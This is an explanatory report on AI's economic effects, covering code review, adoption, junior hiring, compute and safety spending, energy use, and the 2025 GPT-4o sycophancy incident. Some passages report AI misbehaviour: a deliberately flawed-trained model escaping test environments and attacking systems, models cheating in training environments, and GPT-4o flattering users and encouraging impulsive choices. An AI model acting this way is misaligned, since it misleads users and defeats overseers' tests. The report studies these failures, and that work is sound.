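Human reviewers could not keep up with the total number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. Each reviewer had about twice as many to review, and the company coped mainly by handing review to AI.

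| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

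Code quality did not suddenly fall afterward. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these are weak tests, because they would miss undiscovered security holes and code that works today but that no one at the company understands well enough to change next year.

The study also cannot show how much of the gain came from better models, because they arrived at the same time as more practice and a company-wide push. Three important models were released during the study, and the researchers tried to measure a jump in output after each. When they repeated the calculation with an invented release in August 2025, a month with no launch, they found an "effect" as large as for the real ones.

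This company was a very favourable setting for AI, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. Even there, the gain varied with the age of the code. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories started since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The difference fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers on large, mature projects, though the newer repositories at this company also use more modern technology, which may explain part of it.

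Open-source projects offer a partial check on the finding about review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that had no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few heavy users probably caused much of it. Among contributors classed as operators of AI "fleets", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI received no explicit review before they were closed, although two-thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing.

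### From written code to software that people use

A merged pull request still needs more work before it becomes a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied these later stages in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, then compared the two groups over time. They first measured commits, the sets of changes that programmers save as they work.

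Programmers made 40 per cent more commits with tools that complete a line as they type. The cumulative gain reached 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 per cent with agents that work by themselves. Most of this increase did not carry through to software released to the public.

| Stage | Increase linked to AI |
|---|---|
| Commits | Up to 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |
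| Total use of apps in four large marketplaces | None found |

The figures for projects and releases come from MIT Sloan's account of the work. They are close to what the bottleneck formula would give if writing code were about 36 per cent of the job, because doing that share 2.8 times as fast makes the whole job go 1.3 times as fast. This is only a rough analogy, because a commit is not a fixed amount of work and an agent may save its changes more often than a person does.

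Demirer and colleagues describe human effort as the weak link, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how readily one can replace the other. At 0.25, if AI became 10 per cent cheaper relative to people's time, firms would raise their use of AI relative to people by only about 2.5 per cent. At zero, no amount of AI could make up for a missing reviewer or tester. The bottleneck formula assumes an elasticity of zero for the work that AI does not speed up.

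Matching does not remove every difference between the two groups. A developer may start using an AI agent because she is beginning a busy project, in which case her commits would have risen anyway. Releases may also lag behind code by months, so the newest agents could still have a larger effect. The lack of growth in total use is harder to explain by delay alone. People have limited time to spend on their phones, and a new budgeting app may take users from an old one. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which may account for some of the benefit.

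An older generation of tools produced a much smaller gain. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written code in the work of about 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, but this raised developers' output of code by only 3.6 per cent.

The rise from 40 to 180 per cent across generations of tools is evidence against the strong form of the claim, because people produced much more code with better AI. But each generation combined new models with new software around them. By the last stages, the differences between tools may also matter less than how much time people have to test, release and use the results.

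### What counts as adoption

AI can raise output only if people use it, and estimates of how many do vary widely. Employ America, a policy research group, notes that 3.7 per cent of firms reported using AI in the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers a large sample of firms, in September 2023, the earliest edition with a figure. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which close to half of American workers had adopted AI.

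The figures count different things and have different dates. If 99 firms have five employees each, one has 5,000, and only the large one uses AI, then 1 per cent of firms have adopted AI, but that one firm employs 91 per cent of the workers. Surveys of firms may also miss staff who use a chatbot without telling the manager who fills in the form.

The Census Bureau at first asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services, and later asked about AI in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. A rise from the old series to the new one therefore combines real growth with the effect of the broader definition. Only answers to the same question can show a trend.

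Other recent figures use different definitions. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed German firms in mid-2026, mostly through their chief executives, and asked how often the respondents themselves used AI. He et al. cite a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

| Who or what was counted | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms that reported using AI, September 2023 | 3.7% |
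| German managers who use AI at least several times a week (Rost and Stephany) | 67% |
| Programmers who say they use AI daily (Stack Overflow) | Over 70% |
| Pull requests with traces of AI in open-source AI projects (*Comprehension Audits*) | 17% |
| Pull requests labelled as AI-written at one company (He and colleagues) | About 90% |

The first three rows rely on self-reports. Someone who tried a chatbot once and someone who uses one for six hours a day may both answer yes, and a manager whose board wants to hear about AI has a reason to overstate its use. The last two rows come from records of work, which are also imperfect. Traces of AI in open-source code give only a minimum for its use, because programmers can paste in AI-written code without leaving any sign. The company's label shows only what the company attributed to AI.

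None of these figures measures the benefit of using AI. A firm counts as an adopter whether it replaces a good search tool with a worse chatbot or uses AI to double its sales.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

Employment data might reveal effects that surveys miss. The most disputed evidence concerns people early in their careers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, economists at Stanford, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, in firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by "exposure" to AI, based on ratings of which tasks a language model could help with.

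Total employment grew by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in data to July 2025. It comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing jobs.

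Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. This matters for the weak form of the claim because exposure ratings describe what a model can do in an occupation, and employment results differed by age within occupations that had the same rating. The kind of use seems to matter too. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where records of Claude conversations show people handing over whole tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no similar decline where people mostly used Claude to help with their own work.

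They call these patterns descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them, because their own checks leave other explanations open. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT appeared, although the later fall went well below the old level. Allowing for how many people in each occupation have degrees cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 points to 9. The cause could be something else that hurt graduates, or it could still be AI, since a model is best at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring.

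The most serious doubt is about the sample, because the firms in the ADP payroll data are larger than average and have more staff in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the confidence interval for the survey's estimate includes zero.

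Another government source agrees better with the payroll data. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, used records that link employees to employers and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. But it describes the drop in hiring as immediate, which is hard to attribute to firms' use of AI, because almost a year after the release fewer than one firm in 25 told the Census Bureau that it used AI. Firms may have hired less in anticipation of AI's effects, or something else may have started the decline.

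### The case for remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home helps explain the fall in junior hiring. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Most jobs exposed to AI can be done from home, so a study that looks only at AI may attribute the effects of both to AI. When they accounted for both, the link between AI and the fall in junior hiring weakened considerably.

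The timing supports the view that remote work contributed to the decline in junior hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline in the data began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to train remotely. Researchers at the New York Federal Reserve found that the gap between younger and older workers returned to normal after 2020 in in-person jobs such as nursing, but not in jobs that can be done remotely. They estimate that remote work could account for up to 64 per cent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026).

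Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrank only slightly, from about 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that cannot be done from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data. Brynjolfsson's team used payrolls and defined junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and defined junior workers by role.

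The decline began before ChatGPT, so AI cannot easily explain it. But the gap was still widening in 2026, years after the shift to remote work, which makes remote work a difficult explanation too. Both may have contributed, and they may be connected, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

Jobs in exposed occupations can disappear without any rise in unemployment, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop still counts as employed. The payroll findings are therefore consistent with a 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu, summarised by Rost and Stephany, which found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates relative to other workers. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss of exposed jobs, and total employment of 22-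 to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent.

It is also unclear whether graduates suffer most. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not to blame for rising unemployment among young people, because unemployment has risen both for those with degrees and for those without, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. But *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which used a monthly government survey, found that within the more exposed occupations the decline was among young workers without a degree. Unemployment also rose by 0.55 percentage points among graduates who had last worked in those occupations.

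Results from other countries are also mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on total employment, and a British study that found firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors. Rost and Stephany mention a study of job advertisements in 110 economies that found a relative decline in exposed occupations, but the decline was not significantly stronger for junior posts.

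In their own study, the researchers asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and randomly varied whether the work was standardised or required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers were less willing to use AI in place of a new junior employee when the work was complex, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also thought human oversight was more important for complex work, but only by 0.15 points. The case was hypothetical, and managers may act differently when they see the wage bill. But because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the result is good evidence that managers care about what a junior employee does as well as about rank. A firm could keep more junior posts by giving junior employees more complex work, whatever model it uses.

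### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Some economists would expect small effects at this stage even from a technology that later transforms the economy. The standard comparison is with the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Owners put machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, and the whole system turned even if only a few machines were working. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but at the end of the century electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories.

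Many of the owners who switched replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. A factory could then be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and a fault in one machine no longer stopped the rest. This required new buildings and people who knew how to design and run them, and owners were slow to scrap old factories that still made money. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

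In the bottleneck formula, replacing the engine improved *s* for a small part of the process, while redesigning the factory raised *p*. The motors also improved over those forty years, but an engineer who tested one in 1900 could not have predicted from the test when factories would benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower process in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. They expect the large economic effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They think adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, courts and banks have good reasons to demand evidence before they change.

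### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

The best reply is that AI can help a company adopt it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. AI can write the software that connects it to a company's records, explain to new users how to use it, and take on the next stage of the work when that becomes the bottleneck. It also reaches customers through computers and networks they already own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this argument furthest in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted AI that could join a company much as a remote employee does. The company would not have to reorganise around it, so adoption could be slow for a long time and then suddenly speed up.

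Aschenbrenner's argument depends on *p* growing quickly without much effort from the organisation. The company that He and colleagues studied is a fair place to check this, and its data partly support each side. AI-written pull requests there rose from almost none to about 90 per cent of the total in roughly a year, while electric motors took decades to reach half of factory power. When review became the bottleneck, AI took over much of the reviewing within months, as critics of the slow-adoption view would predict.

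Other results at the same company look more like those from David's factories. Output barely changed on the date of the order, and individual developers took about nine months of use to double their output. Gains were small and uncertain in the older code, much as they were in multi-storey buildings full of shafts. Managers also had to decide which changes could go ahead without a person's approval. A software company can relax the approval requirement because it can usually undo a bad change in minutes, whereas a hospital cannot do that with a wrong dose.

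AI companies' revenue is strong evidence of fast adoption but much weaker evidence of large effects, although people often cite it as proof of impact. Customers who pay for AI expect a benefit, but the benefit may not grow as fast as their spending. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about twenty times as much. Pull requests per developer grew by a factor of about 1.7 over the same months, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The tool may still be good value compared with an engineer's salary, but Anthropic's revenue from this customer grew far faster than the customer's output, and the same could be true of the industry as a whole.

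The figures from Demirer and colleagues are a harder test for the critics. AI can speed up coding, testing and even publishing an app, but it cannot give people more time to use apps. Software sold to businesses may escape that limit if it saves them money, and app marketplaces would not record this. If AI is removing bottlenecks as quickly as its advocates expect, the increase in releases should begin to catch up with the increase in commits as companies adopt the newest agents. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of the gap between the two increases should remain years from now, even with much better models.

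## Where computing power and skilled people go

Much of the extra code that AI produced never became finished software, probably because people lacked time for the rest of the work. A developer must divide both computing power and people's time among different uses. Suppose a company has just finished training a model. It can run a thousand copies or a million, let each one work for a minute or a week, and set them to design medicines or advertisements. It can employ a large team to check their work or release it without review. These choices affect the results, even though the model would get the same score on a capability evaluation in every case.

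### How many copies can run

The number of copies, or agents, that can work at once follows from a simple division:

**Agents running at once = chips × tokens per second from each chip ÷ tokens per second for each agent**

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a company has 100,000 chips, each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, and each agent needs 50 tokens a second. Together the chips produce 100 million tokens a second, which is enough for 2 million agents.

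Better figures exist for the last two. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how fast Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The researchers calculated speeds from the chips' specifications, then adjusted them to fit 111 test runs of a very similar model. They assumed that users would accept no less than about 35 tokens a second. The table applies their estimates to 100,000 chips.

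| Text the model takes in before writing 1,000 tokens | Tokens per second from each chip | Agents on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 5,900 | 17 million |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 1,800 | 5 million |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 150 | 420,000 |

The assumed 1,000 tokens a second falls inside this range, but the number of agents varies fortyfold depending on how much text each one handles. Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than commercial models such as GPT-5.5, so a company could run fewer copies of those models on the same chips.

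A running copy of a model is not equivalent to an employee. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated how many people's work OpenAI's chips could do, counting only tasks AI can already perform. GPT-5 was producing an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so by that measure GPT-5 matched about 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million people.

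Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which compares the chips with a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power, gives only about 100,000. Because the estimates are so uncertain, the calculation is more useful for showing what the number of workers depends on than for the number itself. It depends on the model as well as the number of chips, since a model that needs a tenth as many tokens per task lets the same chips do ten times the work. Somebody also has to find millions of suitable tasks and use the results.

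### How developers divide their computing power

A chip that is running a model for a customer cannot train the next model at the same time. The best public estimates of how developers divide their chips come from Epoch AI, which relies largely on press reports about the companies' finances.

| | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) |
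| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |

None of these figures comes from audited accounts. OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents it showed investors that September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI doubled a reported $1 billion for research because OpenAI spreads that cost over several years. Anthropic's spending on users is calculated from its reported revenue and profit margin.

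The final training runs, which produce the released models, account for only a small part of the first column. Most of the rest goes to experiments and unreleased models. Epoch AI found the same pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. At MiniMax, final runs took about 12 per cent of research computing, excluding its video models, which is close to OpenAI's share. A rule that counts only each model's final run would therefore miss most of the computing power used to make models more capable.

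OpenAI's shift towards serving users increases the impact of its existing models, because more people can use them for longer. There may still not be enough capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's ability to run a model of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. The demand figure is less reliable because published token counts mix small and large models.

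If demand outruns supply, the price of using large models will rise. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models, while businesses pay for the largest ones to do valuable work such as coding. Anthropic has already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. Test scores for the best model would then describe a model most people rarely use, although smaller models have so far caught up quickly.

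### What a larger budget bought in mathematics

Tests on unsolved mathematical problems show how much the budget can matter. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, of which over 600 remain open. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs or disproofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. All five used the same harness, so differences between harnesses don't complicate the comparison as they did for the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

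GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, so at this budget the choice of model determined whether any were solved.

An accident in the same run shows the effect of the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs at Sol's prices, which are about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore continued until they had actually cost between $545 and $572. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1931, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because the attempt cost $405, above the $300 limit. Astra thus solved two problems with a $300 limit and three with a limit of about $550. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the budget display overstated how much money Astra had left, and Astra might have worked differently with the correct figure.

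Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of the cheapest success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

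The 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,000 altogether, so almost all the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Someone who had known in advance which five problems Astra could solve could have bought one solution to each for a total of $1,586. Mathematicians with a sense of which problems are ready to be solved may therefore be able to save a great deal of computing power. The extra attempts varied too much in budget and method to show how quickly solutions accumulate as spending grows.

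By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI's list does not give the cost of the solutions, so it cannot show how much of OpenAI's success came from a better model and how much from heavier spending.

People also have to understand the proofs. Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but expressing the proof in Lean can take a lot of code. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof from an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines. After a proof has been checked, mathematicians still have to work out which of its ideas are new and where else they might apply. Adamczewski and Bloom write that this work "has only begun" for Astra's five solutions. If companies produce proofs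 by the hundred, the number of specialists with time to read them may limit what mathematics gains.

### Who has the chips and the people

A few companies control a large share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest American developers used in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

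| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals are wide for Google and Meta because outsiders do not know how those companies divide their chips between their AI laboratories and other uses. Another Epoch AI estimate is that OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that the five together probably used less than half. The remaining chips do other work, such as running AI for cloud customers and for companies' own products.

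University researchers have much less to spend on computing than large technology companies do. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or roughly $95,000 a minute. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the entire $220,000 Erdős project in less than two and a half minutes, while a university mathematician would probably need a large grant to fund it. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, enough for one attempt at an Erdős problem every day.

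Cheaper access to finished models can narrow part of this gap. Anthropic has offered 10,000 scientists free use of Claude to start with. But a subscription does not let a university train a leading model or repeat a company's experiments to check its claims. The companies also employ many of the people with the relevant skills. By one outside estimate, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together have more than 11,000 staff, although not all are researchers.

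The difference between countries is harder to measure. Epoch AI's estimates imply that MiniMax spent about $45 million on final training runs in 2025. Even if those runs were only a tenth of its research computing, the total would be about $450 million, or a ninth of what Anthropic spent. MiniMax is a young company and does not represent all of China, where much larger technology firms also develop AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind American ones, but his company competes with the firms that make them.

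The location of a data centre is also a poor guide to who benefits from it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A country could therefore host many chips without having any say over which problems they are used for.

### What goes to safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to safety research. It had just set up a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that its computing budget never came close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to Quartz, one person said OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get 20 per cent a year for four years or 5 per cent a year. In 2026 the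 *New Yorker* put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned, and did not immediately reply to Quartz's questions. It later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general. On that reading, other teams' safety work would count too, so the small share Superalignment received would not prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

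Even if kept in full, OpenAI's promise of a fifth of the computing power it had "secured" might have amounted to little, because the amount was fixed while the company's total grew quickly. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s in use at the end of 2023. If "secured" meant chips already in use, a fifth of that is only about 1 per cent of what it used two years later.

More recent figures cover staff as well as computing power. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, counted 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles after the companies declined to provide numbers. In September 2026, Anthropic published its own estimate that safety work used 6% of AI research compute in July, according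 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

| What the figure measures | Share | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment's part of OpenAI's computing power | 1–2% | Press investigation |
| Safety staff at four developers, 2026 | About 3.4% | Outside estimate from public profiles |
| Safety work's part of Anthropic's research computing, 13–20 July 2026 | About 6% | Company's own estimate |

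OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Mint that the staff count was too low, but none gave a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the count of 119 "materially understates" how many people worked on it. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said that an extensive team contributed across the company. xAI did not respond. The objection has some merit, because an engineer who trains a model to be both useful and honest is hard to classify. Anthropic's 6 per cent figure has the same problem, because the company decided what to count as safety work.

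That 6 per cent also covers only one week and excludes the chips that serve customers. If Anthropic still divided its computing power as it did in 2025, safety work used less than 4 per cent of the total. A low share does not prove neglect of safety, because some safety research needs skilled people more than chips, and a large budget can be spent on poor research.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a clear account of what extra people can achieve. Starting in April, the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

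That spring Anthropic was also short of people to check its training environments, the practice tasks a model learns from through trial and reward. It was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one the automatic checks flagged. In April it stopped all changes for about a month. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or ways for the model to cheat, and brought them back only after repairs. Reviewers still dismissed some real faults as false alarms.

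To learn what such faults can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. None of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is evidence that models differ in safety, but also that the difference can come from how a company assigns its staff, since a shortage of reviewers can let flawed environments into training.

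Anthropic acknowledges that its effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and its models reached real computer systems during some of these evaluations. In November it announced a further move of more than 100 employees to safety projects. Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. These are the company's own accounts, and the number of staff transferred does not measure how much safer its systems became.

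Safety also takes computing power away from other work. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it needs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure is unrelated to the 20 per cent OpenAI pledged for research in 2023. If all of a company's chips were busy and every task carried that overhead, the company would complete about 17 per cent less work.

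A company that wants more computing power for safety research can take it from customers or from research on new capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these choices in an economic model of a period of rapid AI progress. Taking chips from customers does not delay new capabilities. Taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. Which choice harms customers less depends on how much they stand to gain when the period ends.

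In Gan's main case, shifting chips from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. This illustrates how allocation could matter a great deal. But the starting probabilities are assumptions, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces such a risk, so regulators cannot use the result to decide what share of chips to require for safety research.

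### Electricity for one request and for all of them

A single chatbot message uses little electricity. OpenAI reported about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and roughly half its computing served users. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. If the half that served users had run at full power all day, each message would account for about 6 watt-hours, as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in a little over half an hour. The true average is probably lower, because the same computers also served businesses' software, did not always run at full power, and probably handled more messages by December.

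Together, those messages use a great deal of electricity. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity could supply about 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI. That capacity also covers OpenAI's research and training, and the company may not have used all of it.

This growth happened despite better efficiency. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold and its electrical capacity grew about 9.5-fold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, even though each watt came to support nearly twice as much computing. If demand for tokens grows tenfold in a year, the energy used per token has to fall by 90 per cent to keep total energy use the same.

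Efficiency also adds to demand, because cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile. Many of these uses are long agent sessions rather than short questions. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.6 needs about 40 times as much chip time to write 1,000 tokens when it handles 128,000 tokens of text as when it handles 8,000. If people give agents longer jobs, the average request could use more energy even as chips and models become more efficient.

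## Incident reports

Much of the evidence about what happens when an AI system fails comes from incident reports, in which a company, a journalist or an outside investigator reconstructs the failure afterwards. Figures on chips and staff help show how widely a company can use a model and how well it can supervise it, but they do not cover these failures. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, incident reports deal with harm that no one had planned to study, in deployed systems.

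### A GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

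OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests mainly checked whether the model would help a malicious user or give bad answers about subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model. OpenAI then gave the update to a few users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version.

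The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial liked the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the test and trial results, despite the concerns of a few testers.

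The fault probably arose during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked useful alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

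An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the other signals and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up two-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Giving user ratings more weight can therefore train a model to flatter even if nobody intends it.

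The user trial was poorly suited to detecting the model's flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had been used in training. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased. The case suggests that adding a human interaction evaluation does not always make testing safer. The trial with real people was misleading, while the testers who simply read the model's answers judged it more accurately. A set of questions designed to tempt the model into flattery might have worked better than either.

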